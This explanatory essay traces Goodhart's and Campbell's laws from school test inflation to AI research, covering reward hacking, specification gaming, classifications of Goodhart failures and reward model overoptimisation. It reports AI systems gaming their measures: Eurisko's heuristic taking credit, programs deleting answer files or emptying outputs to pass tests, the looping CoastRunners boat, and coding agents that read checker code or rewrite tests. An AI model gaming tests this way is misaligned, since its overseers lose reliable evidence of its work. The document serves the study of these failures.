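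Klein's team had begun to doubt TAAS after giving three other maths and science tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' average TAAS scores had correlations close to zero with their averages on these tests, from −0.07 to 0.21. For individual pupils, TAAS scores correlated reasonably well with the other scores, at 0.42 to 0.53. One would expect this pattern if schools differed a lot in how much they coached. But the schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions about Texas from them.

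A different RAND team, led by David Grissmer, reported in the same year that Texas pupils tended to score higher on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere. The two studies are easier to reconcile than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggested when it described them as in direct conflict. Grissmer's team compared states on one test, while Klein's compared two tests within a state, and a state can have good schools and inflated scores at the same time.

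### State tests since 2009

The most recent large comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers reading and maths in all fifty states and Washington, DC, from 2009 to 2024, excluding the change across the pandemic. It also excludes periods in which a state changed its test or its pass marks. On average, state test scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005.

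The gap in Texas fourth-grade reading in the 1990s was larger, at roughly 0.09 to 0.17 every two years. But even a gap of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25 if a state kept the same test for ten years. That is about as much as small classes raised third-grade reading scores in an experiment in Tennessee.

Some of this difference may be real improvement rather than inflation. State tests follow the state's own curriculum, so pupils may have improved in topics that NAEP covers less. The paper also mentions teaching to the test, strategic selection of pupils, and cheating, but its data cannot separate these explanations.

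They also show that the audit is noisy. Only about half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes reflects real differences, and the rest is error, largely because NAEP tests a sample of pupils. They therefore combine results from the two tests using the same kind of shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommended to decision-makers. In some cases a state's own test results, corrected in this way, predict its true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP results do, so an inflated measure can still be useful when someone has worked out how inflated it tends to be.

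### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz and his collaborators call it *reallocation* when teachers move time towards what the test covers, as in the example of the ten topics. Pupils do learn the tested topics better. Dropping something unimportant to teach something important is good teaching, and scores become inflated only if the neglected topics also matter.

*Coaching* means teaching details of the test that don't matter outside it. Koretz and Béguin found an example in a preparation book for the Massachusetts state test. Questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the book told pupils to memorise the "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this can find the third side of many triangles on the test without knowing the theorem. Coaching makes even the result for a single topic misleading, whereas reallocation distorts only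 the total.

*Cheating* includes giving pupils the answers, as in Texarkana, or changing their answer sheets afterwards. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a method for detecting it in Chicago's schools. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. When the school system retested some classes under supervision, scores fell sharply in the suspect ones. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept most of their gains.

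Cheating at that rate would not explain gains as large as the Texas miracle. Even if it raised scores in one classroom in twenty by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. But the method misses subtle cheating, so the true rate could be higher.

Cheating can also show up as an excess of scores right at the pass mark. The Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that on New York's high school exams, where 65 was a pass, pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history. No plausible spread of ability would produce such a jump. Teachers had been adding points to papers that had just failed. New York later barred schools from re-marking such papers and stopped teachers from marking their own pupils' exams, and the manipulation largely ended.

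### Audit questions inside the main test

Separate audit tests have practical weaknesses. NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year. Schools may also leave out different pupils from each test, which happened in Kentucky. Critics suspected that the state's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998 because schools excluded more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher checked this by comparing the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported.

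Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the main test, in what they called a *self-monitoring assessment*. Most of the questions stay as they are, but a few test the same subject in ways teachers could not have predicted. Some of these cover parts of the curriculum that the test normally leaves out, and others present familiar content in an unfamiliar form. For Pythagoras' theorem, an audit question might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day and with the same motivation. If they do much better on the predictable questions, coaching may be the reason.

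The 2016 paper by Koretz and colleagues reports the first three trials, all on New York's maths tests. New York suited the trials because scores on its eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores. In the first trial, the researchers added six audit questions to test papers the state was using to try out new material. In the second, each pupil answered up to four audit questions as part of the real test. In the third, the researchers used questions on topics the state had just begun to test.

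The researchers checked whether the gap between scores on the two kinds of question was wider among pupils whose teachers had most reason to coach them, such as those who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. The gap alone would not have shown inflation, because the audit questions might just be harder. In many of the trials, the gap was wider among these pupils, and it also varied with school poverty. Other trials found no such differences, perhaps because a handful of questions per pupil gives a weak signal. The method seems able to detect inflation, but these trials did not show that it can measure how much there is.

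### High stakes or lax security?

Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax test security inflates scores, whatever the stakes, and that researchers have blamed the wrong cause. His main evidence is a pair of reports from 1987 and 1989 by John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia. Cannell was surprised that pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average although they did poorly on other measures. He found that elementary pupils in every state scored above that average. Commentators called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average.

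Other researchers cite Cannell's reports as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests in those reports carried no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. But the schools ran the tests themselves, so staff could read the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time, reuse the same version for years and mark the answers. Phelps also found that scores were more inflated in states with low achievement, whether or not they had a high-stakes programme.

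Much of the dispute is about what "high-stakes" means. Koretz's group counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers published the results, and Phelps fairly objects that this would include almost every test. But a superintendent who inflates scores to avoid embarrassment is still responding to pressure, and Campbell's law does not require that pressure to be official. Cannell's data are therefore better evidence against a narrow claim about formal rewards and penalties than against Campbell's law.

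If high stakes caused score inflation, Phelps would expect, among other things, more of it in states with higher stakes and in grades closer to a graduation exam. These comparisons are weak because states and grades differ in many other ways. A better experiment would give two groups of schools the same exam under strict outside supervision, attach rewards to the results in only one group, and audit both. If Phelps is right, neither group's scores should be inflated.

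The existing evidence supports him on cheating. When New York changed only the marking of its high school exams and kept the stakes the same, most of the extra points disappeared. The Texas results don't support either side, because TAAS had higher stakes than NAEP and was also less closely supervised, with teachers giving it to their own pupils while trained consultants gave NAEP.

Lax security does not explain the inflation attributed to coaching so well. In the 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues, pupils did just as well on new questions of the familiar type, but they should have done worse if their scores had come from leaked answers. In the trials on New York's maths tests, both kinds of question appeared in the same paper under the same supervision, so a teacher who changed pupils' answers would probably have raised the results on both. Yet in many of the trials, the gap between those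 results was wider for pupils near the pass mark, where schools had the most to gain.

Jacob and Levitt found that cheating in Chicago responded strongly even to small changes in incentives, so lax security does more harm when the stakes are higher. Stricter supervision can prevent that cheating, but it can't stop pupils from raising their scores by memorising the 3:4:5 ratio for the sides of a right triangle.

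## How did these ideas reach AI research, and which were invented again?

AI researchers saw these failures in their own programs long before they linked them to Goodhart or Campbell. For years they treated each case as a bug or a funny story. A textbook introduced them to the optimizer's curse in 2009. Goodhart's law became part of their standard account of reward hacking in 2016, but that account still often omits Campbell's law.

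### Bugs and funny stories

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each heuristic a score for its worth. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, rose almost to the maximum score. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. H59 had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

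This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually blocked them from changing a small part of the code. He called the episode a strange "bug" and did not compare it with anything people do.

Lenat was happy with similar behaviour when he entered Eurisko's designs in a 1981 war game tournament, in which players designed fleets of warships under long, complicated rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Its fleet won, and the organisers changed the rules for later years. Lenat remarked that such loopholes had little to do with real naval design. This did not bother him because he wanted to win the tournament, whereas with H59 the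 score was only a proxy for what he wanted.

Researchers who breed virtual creatures and programs had many stories of this kind, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) published 32 first-hand accounts. In these experiments, a computer randomly changes a population, scores each member with a *fitness function*, and copies the high scorers into the next generation. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored them on average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumpers by scoring the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and swung their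 foot into the air.

GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it, was supposed to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers. Because of how the researchers had written the test, that program and all the other candidates then got perfect scores.

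Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved that sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up replication, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He solved the problem by comparing each organism with its ancestors while the experiment ran.

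Among these organisms, fast mutants that happened to stall on the test's inputs survived, and other fast mutants did not. This is *blind selection*, a process that favours high-scoring behaviour without any agent aiming at the score. The result can look just like the conduct of Campbell's police officers, even though the officers knew what their clearance rate was used for.

Lehman and colleagues cite both Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, but they were writing in 2018 about earlier experiments. Most of the stories they collected had spread by word of mouth, and the experimenters had learned about the problem by watching how their own simulated creatures behaved.

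### The optimizer's curse arrives

The optimizer's curse reached AI by a clearer path. Researchers had already noticed in the 1990s that Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, overestimates the value of actions because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. But the name and the general argument came from decision analysis. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explained the curse in the 2009 edition of their textbook. The book separately describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that games its reward for collecting dust by dumping the dust and collecting it again.

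In 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* brought the textbook passage to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and cited Smith and Winkler in full. In the post, Muehlhauser applied the curse to human decision-makers, including a charity evaluator wondering whether to believe enormous estimates of how much good donations could do by reducing AI risk. A reader commented that the big problem would come with a huge number of options, "such as when optimizing a neural network".

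Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law in an undated Arbital page, *Goodhart's Curse*, and applied them to AI systems. Suppose designers give an AI a measure that they hope matches their values. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it will tend to find larger errors in that measure, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

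Yudkowsky's example shows how much it matters when some estimates are noisier than others. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. Smith and Winkler's shrinkage would lower those noisy estimates, but Yudkowsky objects that a wide enough search would also pick out the options for which the shrinkage's assumptions are wrong.

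Arbital names both Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, and gives Goodhart's original claim as well as the slogan, but never mentions Campbell. It also says that nobody had worked out exactly when the combined curse applies. Scott Garrabrant had pointed out that if the proxy and the true objective are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value.

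### Reward hacking gets its name

The term "reward hacking" seems to have entered the literature with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Earlier theorists had studied *wireheading*, in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward. The new term also covered ordinary software bugs and badly chosen objectives. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

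*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. In its example of the law, a designer notices that a robot's success at cleaning an office is proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The other sources include the robot's limited view of the world and the greater chance of bugs in more complicated systems.

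"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites a 1984 reprint of Goodhart's Sydney paper, but the wording it quotes is a version of the later slogan about measures and targets. Its 170 references include nothing by Campbell or by Smith and Winkler. It suggests that a combination of several rewards might be harder to hack, though it warns that some bad behaviour could raise all the rewards at once. Ridgway had doubted the same remedy for human staff sixty years earlier, but the suggestion appears to have been made without knowledge of this.

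*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which Amodei and Jack Clark published at OpenAI in December 2016, describes what became a standard example of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The company had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

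In a post, OpenAI blamed "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which is close to how Campbell would have put it. The post doesn't mention Campbell, Goodhart or even reward hacking. Amodei had co-written a paper that cited Goodhart six months earlier, so the omission is not evidence of what he knew.

### More names for the same thing

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used the term "reward gaming" for one of the problems in a set of simple test environments. Each environment also had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured whether the agent had behaved as intended. The function serves the same purpose as an audit test in schools.

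Victoria Krakovna seems to have introduced the term "specification gaming" in April 2018, as the title of a public list of examples. The list began with 30 cases, mostly from other people's lists. Readers sent in more, and by 2020 it had about 60. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses several examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

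The precursors Krakovna and colleagues give are King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a student who copies another's homework. They mention neither Goodhart nor Campbell. But Krakovna knew Goodhart's law, because she has recommended the list elsewhere as a way to convey the law's importance.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the word "overoptimization" in the first sentence of their 2018 paper and say that people sometimes call this failure Goodhart's law. Somebody probably used the word earlier, since it is a plain one. It became a technical term in 2022, when it appeared in the title of a study of reward models.

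Researchers have never fully agreed on how to use these names. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in use, and notes that the first may often cause the second.

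### The family tree in recent papers

AI papers now tend to give the idea a short history that runs from Goodhart to Manheim and Garrabrant. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) both do this, and both date Goodhart's contribution to 1984, nine years after he presented it. They may have taken the reference from earlier AI papers, or the 1984 reprint may be easier to find.

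Because so many researchers rely on Manheim and Garrabrant, their choice of references matters. Garrabrant's first version of their classification, published on LessWrong in December 2017, gave the optimizer's curse as an example of what he called regressional Goodhart. The 2018 paper kept the category but dropped the example. It cites a 2014 LessWrong post by Gregory Lewis for the selection effect. Its seven references include Campbell but not Smith and Winkler, and later papers that cite Manheim and Garrabrant often leave Campbell out.

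The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant, the specification gaming post and the 2022 study of reward models. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), calls reward hacking "fundamentally rooted in Goodhart's Law", which in 2016 was listed as one of six causes. When it explains the law, it gives the slogan without a source and mentions neither Campbell nor Smith and Winkler.

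*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) does still mention Campbell, however, and names two kinds of gaming after him and Goodhart. In the "Goodhart regime", a system shifts its effort from what the evaluation misses to what it measures. In the "Campbell regime", which the paper presents as a conjecture, the system is capable enough to damage the evaluation itself. These labels fit the original examples only loosely. The staff in Campbell's employment office shifted effort to whatever their managers counted, which is the behaviour the paper names after Goodhart. In Goodhart's own example, the depositors who made the Bank of England's equations unreliable were not trying to score well on anything.

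### Borrowed, renamed or found again

AI researchers borrowed the general rules. They used the name "Goodhart's law", but usually stated the law in words that Goodhart did not write. The optimizer's curse was properly credited to Smith and Winkler, at least on LessWrong, but later writers dropped the citation when they classified the effect as a form of Goodhart's law.

Some of the new terms are names for older ideas. "Regressional Goodhart" is largely the optimizer's curse, and "overoptimization" began as a description of what people already called Goodhart's law. "Reward hacking" is only partly a new name, because although AI researchers would now use it for what the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught the answers to the test, it also covers a program that exploits a memory error, which has no obvious counterpart in Goodhart or Campbell.

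The individual cases look like independent discoveries. Lenat could notice that H59 was getting credit for other heuristics' work without a theory of social indicators, and Sims could see his creatures falling over. Researchers also identified the overestimation in Q-learning before Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse.

Citations are not enough to establish how independent these discoveries were. Amodei and Krakovna both left out a law they knew, so a missing reference does not prove that a writer was unaware of the earlier work. The misquoted slogan shows that a writer may also cite a work without having read it. Much of the early knowledge also spread through conversation, so someone who had heard about Soviet nail factories could have recognised the same problem in a computer program without citing anyone.

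The early cases are still useful evidence for the older laws, because the people who reported them were trying to build working systems and had no reason to look for confirmation of Goodhart or Campbell. But the cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and people had little reason to submit anecdotes about fitness functions that worked.

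## What kinds of failure does "Goodhart's law" now cover?

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the one AI researchers cite most, divides the failures covered by "Goodhart's law" into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who wants a high value of a true objective G but can see only a proxy M, so accepts only cases where M is above a threshold. The regulator might be a central bank, an employer or a program that trains another program. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

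### Regressional: picking up the error

Anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the objective. This is *regressional Goodhart*, and its simplest model is

M = G + error

where the error is normally distributed and has nothing to do with G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. In machine learning, best-of-n selection has this problem whenever the reward model's score is an answer's quality plus some noise.

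This is the optimizer's curse, described in terms of the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the expected gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, for a given proxy score when that score equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. If the noise averages zero, this gives the shrinkage formula that Smith and Winkler recommended to decision analysts.

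The new name widens the idea a little. Smith and Winkler wrote about estimates, which can disappoint because they forecast a value. Height is not a forecast of anything in particular, yet selecting by height still picks the wrong players. The name also helps researchers rule out an explanation. In the model used by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward always rises with the proxy. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so either the noise did not fit the model's assumptions or another kind of failure occurred.

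Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* says it is the easiest kind to beat using Bayesian statistics. Both are right, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects the forecast but cannot supply information that the proxy lacks.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, since the proxy was imperfect before anyone selected by it and is no worse afterwards. A calculation mostly supports the objection. If the goal G and the error vary equally, each extra point of the proxy M goes with half a point more of G on average, both overall and among the tenth of cases with the highest M. The correlation between M and G does fall, from 0.71 overall to 0.38 in that top tenth. The Bank of England's equations failed differently, because their coefficients stopped holding.

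### Extremal: leaving familiar ground

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy reaches values so high that conditions no longer resemble those in which people first saw it track the objective. Sometimes the rule was only ever an approximation, like a straight line drawn through the start of a gentle curve. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at a point a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

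Suppose a is 50, x is 0 and y is −20. Raising M from 50 to 60 then lowers G from 50 to 40.

Manheim observes that very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones, so a team that kept recruiting taller players might eventually get worse. Similarly, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues expect that such extremal failures caused most of the fall in gold reward in their experiments.

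### Causal: breaking the link by acting on it

In *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's action breaks the connection between M and G. In the simplest model, some factor X raises both M and G, and the regulator raises M directly without changing G. A teacher who changes pupils' grades does this. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but they will probably become less correlated, because the pupils now differ less in one of the skills that both tests rewarded.

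Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small machine learning example in which a simulated dog gets the most reward for walking in the sun without its coat. The dog can see a barometer and can press a button that sets it to high. The barometer otherwise matches the true air pressure 90% of the time, and high pressure brings sun 90% of the time. Pressure changes at random from one period to the next, so the best plan is to wait indoors for a genuine high reading.

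When the program could not observe the pressure itself, a standard algorithm called A2C learned to wait in all ten training runs. Another, DQN, learned in all ten to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. Rain is as likely as sun after a press, and the DQN dogs earned 2.05 on average, against 4.15 for the others. Ashton suspects that DQN failed because it learns from stored experiences that don't record whether the dog had pressed the button, so it credited false high readings with the rewards that followed genuine ones.

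The reward in this example was exactly what the designer wanted, so DQN was not reward hacking. It lost reward because it treated a sign of good weather as a cause of good weather.

### Adversarial: another agent with other aims

In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two situations. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator offers a reward and the agent finds an unwanted way to earn it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In *adversarial misalignment*, there need be no reward. The agent knows which measure the regulator will select by and acts first:

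M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X

Here M_R and G_R are the regulator's proxy and objective, M_A and G_A are the agent's, and X is a part of M_R that has no bearing on G_R. Suppose X and G_A can each be +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The agent removes the cases where X and G_A differ, which leaves only high values of M_A. The regulator then selects for a high M_R, which favours cases where X is +1, and in all of those that remain G_A is also +1. The agent achieves its objective without falsifying the regulator's proxy.

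*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known procedure. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to move the price, as Enron legally did. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes coding agents that read the source code of the program that checks their work and extract the expected outputs.

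### Where the older laws belong

Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed. They place Campbell's law closest to adversarial misalignment, which fits Campbell's first law, about pressure to corrupt the indicator. For example, police officers who knew how their superiors would judge them delayed recording crimes until they had solved them.

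Goodhart's own case fits several categories. It is mainly causal, because the Bank's reform changed how banks set deposit rates and so broke the link the Bank relied on. It is also extremal, because the Bank applied an equation from the years of the cartel to a market without one. If central banks chose their preferred measures of money partly because of a lucky record, some of the later disappointment was regressional. The case does not fit easily into the adversarial category, because the companies that moved their cash in 1972 were not trying to influence M3.

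The Lucas critique also describes a causal failure, because a new policy changes how firms behave. Firms have their own goals, but they are not trying to corrupt a statistic when they plan around inflation.

The scheme barely covers Campbell's second law, that using an indicator damages the process it monitors. The cobra effect is the closest match, because the story ends with more cobras than before. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a lost connection between proxy and objective, and a process can suffer while its indicator stays accurate. In Vietnam, a correct body count could still have given soldiers a reason to kill. The damage can also outlast the measure. The scheme gives each state of the world a fixed value and does not describe how using a proxy now limits which states are possible later, so it would need a model of change over time to cover the law properly.

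### When answers grow longer

Suppose a chatbot's answers get longer during training because the people who rate them favour length. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart, and one can argue for all four kinds:

- If the taste for length is unrelated to quality, it is error in the score, and selecting the top-scoring answer picks up some of that error. This is regressional.
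- If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length is only a symptom of information, and padding produces the symptom alone. This is causal.
- If length helps up to 300 words, say, and the reward model has seen few longer answers, the score may keep rising after quality has stopped. This is extremal.
- If the model has learned that raters like length and pads its answers for that reason, it is adversarial.

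A developer could test some of these explanations. If long answers from the original model are better than short ones, but padding the short ones doesn't improve them, the failure is causal. Ratings of padded and unpadded versions of the same answer might then correct the reward model. If the original model's answers stop improving beyond a certain length, the failure is extremal, and the developer needs to collect more ratings of long answers for the reward model.

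Neither remedy works if raters really give padding higher marks, because the reward model would then predict the ratings correctly and the fault would lie in the ratings. Training from human feedback uses ratings as a proxy for quality and a reward model as a proxy for the ratings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only the gap between the reward model and the ratings, because their gold reward supplied all the ratings.

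Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish selecting from intervening, a distinction the causal category depends on. Each update only favours the higher-scoring answers among those the model produced. But after thousands of updates, the model may write padded answers that the original model almost never wrote, much as if someone had set the length directly.

### Overlapping labels and missing sizes

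Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the four kinds often occur together, and this overlap leads people to use the labels inconsistently. Belenky and colleagues give different labels to two examples that seem to be the same failure. They call it extremal when a user asks for high test coverage and gets tests that check nothing, and causal when a user asks for unit tests and gets tests that pass without any real work behind them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, describes regressional Goodhart as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a higher proxy value is always better on average.

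The labels also don't indicate how much damage to expect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the objective plus an error, as in regressional Goodhart. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the objective falls as the proxy rises among the top scores. Regressional Goodhart can therefore be mild or harmful, depending on the distribution of the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the outcome benign if further optimisation helps, weak if it becomes useless and strong if it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that depend on the objective.

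Goodhart has helped to quantify gaming by people. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a formula that scores people on characteristics they can falsify at a cost. If the formula gives a characteristic the weight β, and falsifying it by a costs ca²/2, each person falsifies it by β/c and raises the score by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the distortion of the score.

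### Does "adversarial" belong on the list?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it refers to agents while the other categories are mostly statistical. Manheim replies there that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure and the other three labels describe how the proxy diverged from the objective, so a failure can be both adversarial and causal.

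*Multiparty Dynamics* had already removed adversarial failures from the list of single-agent failures and listed failures caused by interactions between agents separately. One of these, accidental steering, can happen without any agent being hostile. For example, if a system behaves differently once a metric passes 10, three agents that each raise the metric by 4 will cause a failure that none of them could cause alone.

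A broader problem is that the label covers both agents that know what the regulator wants and processes that know nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment requires knowledge. Belenky and colleagues also apply "adversarial" to a chatbot that training has made too agreeable, and treat the training signal itself as the adversary. But that training is blind selection, like the evolution of the digital organisms that passed Ofria's test. The difference affects which remedies work. Keeping a measure secret may stop an employee from aiming at it, but training can find a flaw in a hidden reward by trial and error as long as it receives the scores. Applying the label to a model doesn't establish whether the model knows that it is gaming a measure, which has to be tested by experiment.

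### Rival classifications

Mateusz's post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts failures by what the decision-maker got wrong: which things cause which (structure), how strongly (function), or how much chance is involved (randomness). Causal Goodhart is an error about structure, and extremal Goodhart is an error about function. The post treats adversarial Goodhart as just a case of the world having changed since the decision-maker learned about it. But an adversary tends to change the world where the decision-maker's model is weakest, and Mateusz warns against treating such changes as random noise.

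The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues classifies reward hacking by what the model exploits: a surface feature such as length or flattery, a shortcut such as made-up reasoning that leads to a correct answer, a weakness in the judge, or the surrounding system, as when a coding agent rewrites its tests. Long answers fall under surface features regardless of why length stopped predicting quality, so the classification is easier to apply than Manheim and Garrabrant's but less useful for choosing between the two kinds of extra ratings.

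All these schemes assume a definite objective that the proxy can miss. In later work on metrics, Manheim adds cases where the objective is unclear or contradictory. Schools, for instance, are supposed to prepare pupils for jobs, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, and people seldom agree on how to rank these aims. When the aims conflict, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of them, even before anyone tries to raise it.

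## How fast does true quality fall behind when a reward model is optimised?

The four Goodhart labels don't quantify how quality declines, but developers need to know how far they can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure this. Paying people to compare enough answers to track true quality at many levels of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the people.

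### A model in place of the human

The large model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI had earlier trained it on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the true quality of an answer, called it the *gold reward*, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. To serve as proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, without using the gold reward in the optimisation, and measured the gold reward of the results.

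One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one a small proxy model scored highest was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred, it was a rambling definition of a tornado, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

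### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. They set the average gold reward of the original model at zero and fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises and β how strongly the curve bends down.

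The square root has a simple explanation for best-of-n. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed and the proxy is perfect. The best of n answers is then about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average when n is large. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is close to log n − 1, so quality rises roughly in proportion to d. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9, and d is about 2.4.

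The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, this decline is very slow as the developer generates more answers. If quality peaked at n = 1,000, and the formula still held at that distance, a developer would need about 50 billion answers per question to lose the whole gain.

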